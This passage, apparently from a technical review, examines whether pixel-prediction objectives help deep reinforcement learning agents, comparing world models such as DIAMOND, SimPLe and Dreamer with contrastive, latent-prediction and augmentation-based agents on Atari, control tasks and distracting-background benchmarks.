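Over DIAMOND's ten best games, the mean human-normalised score fell from 3.05 with three denoising steps to 1.96 with one. Each one-step result comes from a single run, and one step did better in three of the games. The Breakout score also fell, from 132.5 to 50.8, although Alonso and colleagues describe the game's transitions as deterministic, so blurring of random outcomes can't fully explain the lower scores.

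### Small details that change the game

Alonso and colleagues also compared DIAMOND's frames with those of IRIS, a world model that compresses each frame into a short list of discrete codes. Both models were trained on the same 100,000 recorded frames. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again in successive frames. In its version of Road Runner, the small dots the player should collect appeared inconsistently. These errors cover only a few pixels, but an agent trained on such frames can't reliably learn what to chase and what to avoid.

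DIAMOND also played these games better, scoring 3,699 in Asterix against 854 for IRIS, and 20,673 in Road Runner against 9,615. The two agents learn their policies in similar ways, so Alonso and colleagues attribute the difference to the world model. But both world models learn a distribution over frames, so the comparison is better evidence of the harm done by lossy compression than of the value of density estimation.

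| Agent | Parameters | Network runs per simulated step | Training time per game | Mean score, 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 30 million | 16 | 4.1 days | 1.05 |
| DreamerV3 | 18 million | 1, without an image | Less than 1 day | 1.10 |
| DIAMOND | 13 million | 3 | 2.9 days | 1.46 |

DIAMOND has the best mean and the fewest parameters of the three, but it takes about three times as long to train as DreamerV3. Removing noise from simulated frames takes up about 35% of each training update. DIAMOND's advantage is also uneven. It scored 20 in Bank Heist, against 649 for DreamerV3. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 0.64, the same as STORM's, a world model with discrete latent states.

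### Most of the bits are not about the future

The drawbacks described so far are mostly computational. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) also object to how the model uses its capacity. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks out one of 1,024 categories contains only 10. A model that has to account for every detail of the image may devote most of its capacity to relationships within the image and ignore the context it was supposed to use.

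The log loss makes this precise. If the prediction model is perfect, its average loss is

H(x′) − I(x′; z)

H is now the entropy of the next image, and I is the information the latent state carries about that image. Only I depends on the encoder.

The agent's position in the 6 by 6 grid takes 5.2 bits to encode. If the agent moves at random from a known square in the middle, its next position must be one of four neighbours, which saves 3.2 bits. The random two-level pixel flicker from the previous section adds 7,056 bits per frame. The loss is then about 7,061 bits for a useless encoder and 7,058 for a perfect one, a difference of less than 0.05%.

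The flicker would not harm a perfect model, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the encoder does. But a model that gave each pixel a 52% chance of being bright, instead of 50%, would have a loss about 8 bits per frame higher. Correcting that small error would improve the loss more than everything the encoder could learn about the agent's position. Flicker this simple is easy to learn, but a model can be slightly wrong about real textures, shadows and reflections in far more ways.

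### A harder problem with a clearer signal

This suggests that pixel prediction should need more data than an objective that ignores the noise. But Misra and colleagues give nearly identical guarantees for pixel prediction, which they call forward modelling, and for a contrastive method that learns to tell real pairs of frames from shuffled ones. For each method, the number of videos needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate networks and with 1/m², where m is the method's own margin between hidden states.

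Forward modelling usually needs the larger set of candidate networks, because its networks must describe a whole image while the classifier only answers yes or no. But Misra and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that forward modelling always has a margin at least as large:

(c² / 4L²) · m_forward ≤ m_contrastive ≤ m_forward

As before, c measures how well the videos cover the hidden states, and L is the episode length.

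The gap can be large. Suppose the videos show 36 hidden states equally often, and two of them always lead to different next states. The frames that follow those two never overlap, so forward modelling has the largest possible margin, 1. The classifier's margin is an average over all 36 possible next states, only two of which help tell the pair apart. By Misra and colleagues' definition, it is 1/37. With equally large sets of candidate networks, the guarantee for the classifier would require 37², or 1,369, times as many videos as the one for forward modelling.

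A full image is harder to model, but each example can provide more information about the hidden state. These worst-case guarantees weaken the argument that density estimation must need more data, though they don't predict how much data is needed in practice.

### Learning a ratio instead of a density

The contrastive method learns only a density ratio, as Allen and colleagues' objective does, and so avoids density estimation. In van den Oord and colleagues' version, contrastive predictive coding, the network receives N candidate images, of which one is the real future and the others are random images from the data. It gives each candidate a positive score, and the loss falls as the real image's score rises relative to the others.

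By Bayes' theorem, the probability that candidate i is the real one is

r(xᵢ) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ), where r(x) = p(x ∣ c) / p(x)

and c is the context, a summary of what the agent has seen so far. The best scores are therefore proportional to r. The network never has to calculate p(x) or p(x ∣ c), and its scores don't have to add up to 1 over all possible images, which is the condition that makes densities so hard to learn.

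The ratio also handles several possible outcomes without blurring them. Suppose that, over a long recording, the ball is equally likely to be in any of 50 columns, and that after hitting the peg it is equally likely to land in either of two. Those two columns each have a ratio of (1/2) / (1/50) = 25, and the others have a ratio of 0. The grey average of the two outcomes also gets a low score.

Because of this simplification, the network can score an image but can't produce one, so an agent needs a separate model of how its latent states change to practise in simulation. The loss also depends on the number of candidates and where the wrong ones come from. With N candidates, it can show at most log₂ N bits of shared information, so confirming 10 bits takes at least 1,024 candidates. When van den Oord and colleagues applied the method to recorded speech, a simple classifier recognised speech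 sounds from the learned features with 57.3% to 65.5% accuracy, depending on the source of the wrong candidates.

Later work has adapted the method to agents. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) describes a version with a recurrent memory that summarises the whole history, and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) also gives the model the sequence of future actions. Knowing the actions removes one source of uncertainty about the future, as it did for the white boxer in DIAMOND.

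### Random events also weaken latent prediction

Latent prediction removes image noise from the target, but it can't make a random event predictable. If the ball's latent state is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, a network trained with squared error will predict 0, just as the pixel model predicted grey. Worse, 0 may be the latent state for a ball in the middle.

*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) tested how much randomness matters. The agent had to find a hidden goal in an 8 by 8 grid from pictures of its position. It learned action values with a version of DQN, and an auxiliary objective trained it to predict its next latent state. A second term prevented collapse by pushing apart the latent states of randomly chosen images.

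In the deterministic grid, the agent with latent prediction learned faster than an agent with only the second term or one with no auxiliary objective. It also worked with a smaller latent state. The researchers then changed the grid so that, with probability p, the agent moved in one of the three directions it had not chosen. As they raised p from 0 to 0.5, the benefit of prediction vanished.

This result comes from one small grid and concerns a network that predicts a single latent state. A model that predicts a distribution over latent states, as Dreamer does, can represent both outcomes, but it is then doing density estimation again, with a smaller target than images.

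### The bill in compute and the bill in data

Since 2024, researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed to sample from image distributions. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, uses diffusion on compressed video frames. The table shows how its speed and quality changed as they improved the design. Speed is in frames per second on one data-centre graphics card. The quality score is a distance between generated and real videos, so lower is better.

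| Version of the model | Frames per second | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| 64 sampling steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps, no other change | 9.1 | 875 |
| 4 steps, with shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Final design, 4 steps | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training teaches the network to cover in one large step what it would otherwise cover in two smaller ones. It recovered almost all the quality lost by cutting the number of steps. The final model runs slightly faster than Minecraft's 20 frames per second. Training still took a lot of compute. The model has 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

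Other methods sample with even less computation. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes DOLLAR, a video generator that samples up to 278 times faster than the model it learned from.

Training agents inside diffusion models is often still slow. In *Look Back* (2026), 100 policy updates took 7 to 8 minutes in an ordinary simulator and 58.9 minutes in a diffusion world model on the same type of graphics card. Each update needed 480 simulated frames and 4,800 runs of the image network. Training the world model was comparatively quick, taking two and a quarter hours on eight cards.

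Moving diffusion into the latent space makes each run of the network smaller but does not reduce the number of runs. *Valdi* (2026) plans with a latent diffusion model, and its planning time grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps. It saves time by predicting three actions ahead at once, so five predictions cover 15 environment steps.

Faster sampling doesn't reduce the data a model needs. In Atari 100k, DIAMOND learned its image distribution from two hours of play, the same amount as its competitors, so modelling whole frames didn't require extra experience there. More varied worlds need much more data. Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version of their diffusion model, with 381 million parameters instead of 4 million, on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The simulator let players jump again in mid-air, which the real game doesn't allow, because the recordings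 contained too few attempts at this for the model to learn that they fail.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but most of that video can lack action records, which makes it easier to collect. With action records for only 100 of those hours, about 4% of the total, the model still got 85% of the improvement in pixel accuracy that the full set of action records gave.

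## Whether pixel objectives beat end-to-end deep RL

Some researchers think reward alone can teach an encoder what it needs, without pixel losses or the objectives meant to replace them, provided the agent uses its rewards well. The agent can do this by learning from each recorded step many times, altering the recorded images to get several training examples from each, and using a network that stays stable under heavy training. If these researchers are right, a pixel loss should help a weak agent but stop helping once the agent gets better at learning from reward.

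Allen and colleagues' third claim, that pixel prediction only matches end-to-end deep RL, fits this view. Experiments since 2016 support the claim in some settings and contradict it in others.

### Faster starts and lower final scores

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added a pixel reconstruction loss to A3C, an end-to-end agent that learns from many copies of the environment in parallel. They tested it on three maze levels from Labyrinth, a set of 3D levels seen in first person. The agent learned faster at first than A3C alone, but its final scores were lower. The researchers had retuned the learning settings and the weight of the extra loss for each method on each level, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain the result.

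They hypothesize that reconstruction puts too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, because the objects that give rewards are rarely visible. In these mazes the agent gets 1 point for an apple and 10 for reaching the goal, but most of what it sees is walls and floors, often with animated textures. The encoder condenses each frame of 21,168 numbers into 256, and a reconstruction loss pushes it to use many of them to encode the walls. The faster start also makes sense, because the agent has found few rewards early in training, so almost any visual feature is an improvement on what it has.

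Jaderberg and colleagues compared reconstruction with two other pixel objectives. Predicting how much each part of the image would change worked better than reconstruction, and pixel control worked best. Pixel control divides the middle of the image into 400 small cells, and the agent learns which actions would change the pixels in each cell the most. This still trains on pixels, but it teaches the agent what it can affect rather than what the scene looks like.

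The full agent, UNREAL, combined pixel control with reward prediction and extra training of the value function on recent experience. Over 13 levels it reached 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C, and it needed about a tenth of the experience to match A3C's best result. So reward alone was not enough for a 2016 agent, but reconstruction was the wrong objective to add.

### A retuned Rainbow against SimPLe

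Allen and colleagues base their claim of equal performance on an experiment in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019). The experiment compared Rainbow with SimPLe, the agent that learns from its own video predictions. Kaiser and colleagues had reported that SimPLe needed far less play than Rainbow to reach the same scores.

Rainbow stores its past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. Its standard settings suit 50 million steps of play, and van Hasselt and colleagues adapted them to 100,000. Their version uses a smaller network, starts learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and learns after every step instead of every fourth. Each learning target adds up 20 real rewards instead of 3 before adding the network's value estimate.

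This version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score over the 26 games after 70,000 steps, and its median was about 25% higher at 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it won 17 of the games, but it won 16 according to the scores in their table. It learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million samples from its video model, and reading a stored step takes much less computation than generating an image.

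The comparison used scores from SimPLe's first preprint, and Kaiser and colleagues later improved those scores. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the later ones.

| Game | Retuned Rainbow | SimPLe, first scores | SimPLe, later scores | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.3 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 1.9 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Crazy Climber | 16,185 | 39,828 | 62,584 | 35,829 |
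| Road Runner | 9,600 | 5,169 | 5,641 | 7,845 |
| Hero | 6,857 | 1,295 | 2,657 | 30,826 |

Using SimPLe's later scores, Kaiser and colleagues count 13 wins each for SimPLe and Rainbow. Rainbow's published scores have a median human-normalized score of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for SimPLe, but SimPLe has the higher mean, 0.44 to 0.29, mainly because it plays a few games, such as Krull and Crazy Climber, at more than twice the human level.

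*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports similarly mixed results for another retuned Rainbow. This Rainbow reached 24% of the human score in Hero, compared with 10% for SimPLe, but only 50% in Crazy Climber, compared with 197% for SimPLe. It is fair to call the two approaches about equal in 2020, although they did well in very different games.

### Why this was not a test of density estimation

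Allen and colleagues cite the result in a passage about density estimation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of density estimation. SimPLe's policy learns almost entirely from frames generated by its video model, so errors in the model become errors in the policy's experience. Kaiser and colleagues call the effect of the 100,000 real steps on the policy negligible. When pixel prediction is only an auxiliary objective, the policy learns from real images, and poor predictions do much less damage. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, PPO for SimPLe and a form of Q-learning for Rainbow.

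Van Hasselt and colleagues explain their result by comparing a learned model with a replay buffer. If an agent uses a perfect model of a deterministic environment only to predict one step ahead from states it has already visited, the model returns the same transitions that the replay buffer holds. An imperfect model returns those transitions with errors, so it should not do better.

They also show how a learned model can make value learning unstable, using a small example in their appendix. The example has two states and no rewards, so the correct value of both states is 0. The agent estimates the values as w and 2w, where w is a single learned number, and the discount factor is 0.99. The model always predicts state 2 as the next state, but the replay buffer contains both states equally often.

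| Updated state | Error in the estimate | Push on w |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, estimate w | 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w | +0.98w |
| State 2, estimate 2w | 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.02w | −0.04w |

The push on w is the error multiplied by 1 for state 1 and by 2 for state 2. The average push is +0.47w, so w grows without limit from any starting value other than 0. If the world always led to state 2, a buffer of real experience would contain almost nothing but state 2, and w would shrink to 0 as it should. The divergence comes from combining the states in the buffer with transitions that don't match them, and it can happen even when the model is accurate. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that plain replay with a linear value estimate avoids it. They add that SimPLe was stable enough in practice, so the example shows a risk rather than what went wrong in Atari.

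In another of their experiments, which used no images, the agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, and its model was a table of observed transitions. An agent that predicted forwards with this model learned more slowly than one using replay, and took about 2,000 episodes to catch up. When 20% of moves ended in a random neighbouring cell, it never found the best policy. The researchers suspect it failed because the model sampled the next state and the reward separately. A learned model can therefore lose to replay even when it doesn't have to predict pixels.

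Testing whether density estimation hurts performance would require training the same agent with and without a pixel prediction loss, keeping everything else the same. The Rainbow experiment is better evidence for the reward-only view. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that learning after every step mattered more than switching to 20-step targets, so much of the improvement came from using the same rewards more often.

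### Reconstruction in the control suite

The end-to-end baseline was much weaker on control tasks, where soft actor-critic (SAC) did far worse from images than from the true state, as the first section's table showed. Yarats and colleagues tried to close this gap with pixel reconstruction alone. Their agent, SAC-AE, reconstructs only the current frames and has no model of the future, so it needs no density estimation over future images.

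In "Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images", Yarats et al. first trained a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs images from randomly sampled latent states, and trained the policy separately on those latent states. The agent did better the more often they updated the autoencoder, but it still fell well short of SAC trained on the true state. When they let the reinforcement learning loss train the encoder too, training became unstable. They traced this to the random sampling of latent states and to the actor's gradients, which changed an encoder that the value network also relied on.

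SAC-AE avoids both problems. Its encoder is deterministic, and only the value and reconstruction losses train it:

L = ‖D(z) − x‖² + λ₁‖z‖² + λ₂‖θ‖²

The second term keeps the 50 numbers of the latent state small, and the third does the same for the decoder's weights θ. These penalties replace the regularising effect of random sampling.

With these changes, SAC-AE clearly beat SAC from images on six control tasks and matched the world-model agents PlaNet and SLAC. A linear map recovered the cheetah's joint positions and speeds much better from SAC-AE's latent state than from the end-to-end agent's. The researchers also froze the encoder from a trained walking agent and used it to train new agents to stand and to run. Both learned much faster than agents that started from scratch. This is some evidence that a reconstruction encoder is useful for tasks it was not trained on, though the body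 and the scenery stayed the same.

Yarats and colleagues preferred reconstruction to predicting latent states partly because the 2019 DeepMDP paper had found that latent prediction losses can be brittle. DeepMDP is an agent that predicts its next latent state and its reward. The paper attributed the brittleness to conflict between the reward and transition losses and to the difficulty of learning complex dynamics. Allen and colleagues' method later outperformed both DeepMDP and SAC-AE in their control experiments.

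SAC-AE and SAC used the same encoder, learning algorithm and tasks, so comparing them is a reasonably clean test of reconstruction. SAC-AE did far better, but the end-to-end SAC agent barely worked.

### Shifting the images instead

In 2020 two agents, RAD and DrQ, fixed much of the same weakness without a decoder by using image augmentation, as Allen and colleagues' control agent later did. Shifting the image slightly works well in the control suite. An 84 by 84 crop can sit in 289 positions inside a 100 by 100 image, so one recorded step gives 289 slightly different training examples with the same reward.

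RAD simply trains SAC on the altered images. DrQ also averages the value estimates for two altered copies, x₁ and x₂, of the same image:

Q(x, a) = ½ [Q(φ(x₁), a) + Q(φ(x₂), a)]

If the network gives one shifted copy of an image a value of 5 and another a value of 6, the agent uses the average, 5.5. This makes the estimates less noisy, and the encoder learns to ignore small shifts.

Augmentation is therefore a hand-made state abstraction, in which the researcher chooses which images the encoder is trained to treat as the same state. Reconstruction instead trains the encoder to preserve the differences between those images, because the decoder needs the position of everything in the picture to reproduce it.

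A later version, DrQ-v2, scored 682 on walker walk after at most 200 episodes in Wang and colleagues' comparison. SAC had scored 33 after 1,000 episodes. DrQ-v2 also uses a different learning algorithm, so not all of this difference comes from image augmentation, but the result shows how much the 2019 baseline understated the performance of end-to-end learning.

### Many auxiliary losses in one agent

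Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested whether auxiliary objectives still help once an agent uses augmentation. They added different losses to the same SAC agent and used augmented images in every case. The losses included pixel reconstruction of the whole image or only masked patches, contrastive learning, predicting how far an image had been rotated, and predicting actions, rewards or the next latent state. They ran six control tasks for 100,000 steps with 10 random seeds.

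None of the single losses or hand-combined pairs did better than RAD or DrQ. Of the 19 approaches with an auxiliary loss, 11 failed to improve on SAC with a plain random crop. A few, including one trained to classify whether two frames were in the right order, did even worse than SAC without augmentation.

An evolutionary search then set the weights of several losses and the strength of the augmentation, training five agents for each candidate. The search covered all six tasks at once, and its best combination scored slightly higher than RAD and lower than DrQ. This is strong evidence for the reward-only view on these tasks, because the search could have kept any useful loss.

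Their ranking scores each method by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average method on each task, summed over all tasks. The scores therefore depend on which methods are compared, and small differences mean little.

The results on Atari were quite different. Li and colleagues tested Efficient Rainbow, the retuned agent of van Hasselt and colleagues, on seven games with 20 seeds. Augmenting the images for the reinforcement learning loss made the agent worse overall. Pixel reconstruction was the only auxiliary loss that made it clearly better. With reconstruction, the reinforcement learning loss still used the original images, so the comparison comes close to changing only the objective. Allen and colleagues cite this agent's parity with SimPLe as evidence against pixel objectives, yet adding pixel reconstruction improved it.

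Li and colleagues don't know why augmentation helps in one benchmark and hurts in the other. They borrowed the augmentation from CURL, so a version designed for Atari might do better. In their last test, a real robot arm had to reach an object. It learned nothing useful without augmentation, and it did better with a plain random crop than with CURL, DrQ or a combination of losses found by search.

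Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, had already questioned the need for elaborate objectives when backgrounds are distracting. Their simple baseline learned useful latent states without augmentation, a contrastive loss, a world model or a bisimulation-style distance. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to the properties of the data in each benchmark, which fits the contrast Li and colleagues found between control tasks and Atari.

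### The leading agents in 2026

On Atari 100k, the highest scores now come from agents without pixel targets. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human tester in both mean and median score after two hours of play. It learns a model that predicts the next latent state, the reward, the value and the policy, and it plans by searching through possible sequences of actions inside this model. EfficientZero V2 extends the method to continuous control. Its loss is

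L = λ₁L(reward) + λ₂L(policy) + λ₃L(value) + λ₄L(latent)

The loss has no pixel term. Its last term compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the real next image. No gradient flows through the encoder's output for that next image, which makes representation collapse less likely.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, a descendant of Rainbow that does not plan. BBF uses a much larger network and periodically resets part of it to prevent overfitting. It also learns to predict its own future latent states, an auxiliary objective taken from the earlier agent SPR.

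In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DIAMOND, the agent that trains on frames generated by a diffusion model, so that the model predicts latent states instead of frames. The table lists mean scores, mostly from Wang and colleagues' comparison.

| Agent | Mean score | Image target in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 0.44 | Next frame |
| SPR (2020) | 0.70 | None |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.12 | Current frame |
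| JEDI (2026) | 1.45 | None |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 1.46 | Next frame |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.95 | None |
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | None |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | None |

A few games dominate these means. EfficientZero V2 scores 400 in Breakout, where the human tester scored 30.5, and that game accounts for about a fifth of the model's mean. EfficientZero V2 still has the highest median in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 1.29, compared with 0.92 for BBF and 0.49 for DreamerV3.

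*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) improved on BBF by training five copies of it and averaging their value estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 when both agents made two updates per step, using about eight times as much compute. BBF does better with eight updates per step, which the researchers didn't have the resources to run. DIAMOND's interquartile mean is 0.64.

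These results are evidence against pixel targets, but they don't show that training on reward alone is enough. EfficientZero, BBF and their successors all predict latent states, so in Atari the best replacement for a pixel loss so far has been another auxiliary objective.

Wang and colleagues compared four agents on 20 visual control tasks, with 100,000 steps for easy tasks and 200,000 for hard ones. CURL uses a contrastive loss, DrQ-v2 uses only image augmentation, DreamerV3 reconstructs images, and EfficientZero V2 predicts latent states.

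| Task | CURL | DrQ-v2 | DreamerV3 | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 tasks | 437 | 410 | 499 | 726 |
| Cartpole swing-up, rare rewards | 9 | 81 | 392 | 764 |
| Reacher hard | 113 | 203 | 120 | 962 |
| Quadruped walk | 132 | 312 | 123 | 433 |
| Walker run | 275 | 360 | 618 | 475 |

DreamerV3 beat DrQ-v2 on 12 of the 20 tasks. Its advantage was large on the cartpole task with sparse rewards, where an image loss should help most if the argument for pixel objectives is right. But EfficientZero V2 got almost twice DreamerV3's score on that task without an image loss, so the extra training signal doesn't have to come from pixels.

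The best current example of the reward-only view also comes from visual control. The V-Simba agent from the first section performs about as well as latent-prediction agents without any auxiliary objective.

Pixel objectives can come out ahead when agents get more experience. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with ULD, an agent that learns latent dynamics, after 2.5 million steps of Atari, 25 times the usual limit. DreamerV3 scored 4,838 in Alien against 2,834 for ULD, and 7,319 in Asterix against 3,358, but ULD scored higher in Amidar. Wang and colleagues also found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other agents shrinks with more experience. The Atari 100k ranking, which is based on two hours of play, may therefore not hold for longer training.

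### Why whole-agent scores don't isolate the objective

The agents in these tables differ in much more than their training targets, and the other differences can have a large effect on scores. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested three agents with the same kind of latent-prediction loss. BBF had an interquartile mean of 0.84, a BBF with a network five times as wide had 0.72, and their group of five BBFs had 0.96. The group scored a third higher than the wide network, and the difference comes entirely from how the researchers arranged the extra parameters. A gap of that size between a pixel agent and a latent agent is therefore weak evidence about whether pixel objectives help.

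Planning also affects performance. EfficientZero V2 chooses actions by searching through 32 imagined latent states. On hard control tasks it does worse with 16 or 8, although the encoder's training objective stays the same. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND don't search when they act, so some of EfficientZero V2's lead probably comes from its search.

Reported scores for the same agent vary between papers. Wang and colleagues list DreamerV3 at 649 in Bank Heist and 12,250 in Battle Zone, while *NASDAQ* lists 398 and 20,300, although both took their figures from DreamerV3's developers. The number of runs varies too. *Bigger, Better, Faster* averages BBF over 50 seeds per game and EfficientZero over only three. Lim and colleagues ran JEDI with two batch sizes and report the better result for each game, which gives it an advantage over agents run with only one.

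Latent prediction doesn't guarantee a good score either. In *NASDAQ*'s comparison, MR.Q, which predicts latent states, scored 23 in Bank Heist and 6,350 in Battle Zone, far below both sets of DreamerV3 scores.

JEDI and DIAMOND are a better-matched pair. Lim and colleagues kept DIAMOND's setup as close as they could, and both agents have the same number of parameters, about 13.5 million. Their mean scores are almost identical, but JEDI trains in 38 hours and DIAMOND in 98 on the same type of graphics card. JEDI improves most on games where DIAMOND is close to random play, while DIAMOND stays ahead in games it plays well. The objective isn't the only difference between them, because DIAMOND's policy learns from whole images and JEDI's learns from a latent state with a twelfth as many numbers. Lim and colleagues think this smaller input may explain why JEDI does better in games with many possible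 actions.

A more direct test on five games added a decoder to JEDI and let its reconstruction errors train the encoder, and performance fell slightly. DreamerV2 depended on its image loss, but its encoder had little else to learn from, whereas JEDI's encoder already learns from rewards and from a diffusion loss on future latent states.

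## Tests with irrelevant movement in the image

Most comparisons between pixel objectives and other objectives use Atari games or the DeepMind Control Suite, where the images contain little that an agent should ignore. In the control suite, the background, lighting and camera view stay the same, so every change in the image comes from a change in something that matters for the task, as Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite*. A decoder can store the fixed background in its weights, so reconstruction puts almost nothing irrelevant into the latent state. Good scores on plain backgrounds are therefore weak evidence against the claim that pixel objectives hinder abstraction.

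In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a complex background uses up a world model's capacity. They trained Dreamer on the cheetah run task with a plain background and with a complex one, using world models of half, normal and double size. With the plain background, size hardly mattered. With the complex background, all three models did much worse than they had with the plain one, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. The agent needs the same information about the cheetah in both cases, so the complex background must have been using up capacity.

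### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues add three kinds of distraction to six control tasks: background videos, altered object colours and altered camera positions. Each can stay fixed during an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame, while the physics stays the same.

The table shows mean scores after 500,000 steps with moving distractions. The medium setting has twice as many background videos as the easy one, and its colour and camera changes are twice as large. Like SAC, QT-Opt is an algorithm that learns action values.

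| Agent | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 265 | 98 | 86 |
| SAC with random crops (RAD) | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with random crops | 820 | 343 | 103 |

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with the camera turned backwards, so that they saw nothing relevant. At the medium setting, the best agents did only slightly better than these.

The distractions also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. At the medium setting, QT-Opt with random crops kept 52% of its score with only camera changes, 91% with only colour changes and 83% with only background videos. Multiplying these gives 39%, but QT-Opt kept 13% with all three.

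None of these agents has a pixel objective, so irrelevant movement also hurts agents that learn from reward alone. The pixel loss can be blamed only if agents that use one are hurt more. *Policy-shaped prediction* compares DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, with DrQ-v2, which uses only image augmentation, on two tasks with driving videos in the background. On cheetah run, both agents lost about half of their usual score. On hopper stand, DreamerV3 lost 80% and DrQ-v2 lost nothing. This is only moderate evidence that reconstruction adds to the harm, because there were three runs per task and the two agents are very different.

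A video background usually looks different from the robot in front of it, which can help a model tell them apart. Newer tests remove this difference. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that resemble the target to three navigation and manipulation environments, and increases their number over nine levels of difficulty. The target moves as before, so any drop in performance comes from the added objects.

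### Ten moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested their theory of learning from video in three environments. In the first, the agent has 12 steps to find a yellow key in a 12 by 12 gridworld, and it sees only the area around itself. The other two are first-person shooting games built on ViZDoom, a research version of Doom. In the simpler game, the agent has to hit one monster and can move left, move right or shoot. The harder game has several kinds of monster.

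To add exogenous noise, Misra and colleagues drew ten coloured diamonds over every image. The diamonds started each episode with random colours and positions, then moved along fixed paths regardless of the agent's actions. They trained encoders on videos without action labels, froze the encoders, and used PPO to train a policy on the encoders' output.

The experiments compared three objectives that need only video (pixel reconstruction, pixel prediction and a contrastive loss) with ACRO, which also needs recorded actions. ACRO trains the encoder to predict which action the agent took, given the current observation and a later one. The movement of the diamonds in the image doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't help with this prediction.

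Without noise, pixel prediction and the contrastive loss both led to successful policies. Pixel reconstruction worked well in the shooting games but poorly in the gridworld, even with no diamonds on the screen.

With moving diamonds, the contrastive loss failed completely. Misra and colleagues suggest that the encoder could recognise real pairs of frames just by following a diamond. When they trained a decoder on the frozen latent states, the decoded images showed the diamonds but left out important information about the agent's state. Pixel prediction still worked, though much less well in the gridworld, and it got significantly worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. ACRO did best in every environment.

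In another gridworld test, the researchers gave the diamonds new random colours and positions at every step. Pixel prediction still led to a good policy, and adding more diamonds made it only slightly worse. The diamonds looked the same in both tests, so the difference in results came from whether one frame helped to predict the next, which agrees with the theory of independent and exogenous noise.

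These tests are clearer evidence that action labels help than that predicting pixels hurts. The pixel predictor did not receive the actions, so the comparison with ACRO changes the data as well as the objective. Action labels might have made the predictor better at tracking the agent, but storing the diamonds would still have helped it predict the next frame, where they also appear.

### A limit on learning from video alone

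Misra and colleagues' proof that more video can't always make up for missing action labels also shows how large an encoder would have to be. It concerns an encoder that a method learns from video alone and then freezes. Choose an acceptable gap ε between the agent's expected return and the best possible one. Theorem 3 states that if the encoder has at most

2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

different labels, there is an environment where the agent falls short by more than ε, regardless of how many videos the method used or how many episodes the agent plays. For ε = 0.01, the encoder would need more than 2²⁴ labels, or about 16.8 million. These environments aren't hard in themselves. An algorithm that can act in them while it learns its encoder needs only polynomially many episodes.

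Misra and colleagues explain the result with an example of N × N identical mazes, where the agent controls the figure in one maze and other agents control the rest. If each maze has 36 positions, four mazes have 36⁴ (about 1.7 million) joint configurations, and nine mazes have about 10¹⁴. Video without actions doesn't show which maze the agent controls, so an encoder has to keep all of them to be sure of keeping the right one. If the data includes actions, a method can find the maze where the figure responds to them, and it then needs only 36 labels, one for each position.

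The limit applies to every objective that uses only video, whether or not it predicts pixels. It doesn't apply if the encoder keeps learning once the agent starts to act. Video may still be useful in practice, because an encoder trained to predict pixels may learn the agent's own state if that state predicts the next frame better than any other information of similar size. Misra and colleagues give the example of an agent finding its way through a crowd, where memorising every passer-by would exceed the encoder's capacity.

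### Training the encoder alone or together with the agent

Misra and colleagues froze their encoders before the agent learned anything about reward. Most agents train the encoder on both kinds of loss at once. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) found in *When does Self-Prediction help?* that this choice can change whether latent prediction or a loss they call observation reconstruction works better. The target of observation reconstruction is the next observation, so it corresponds to pixel prediction.

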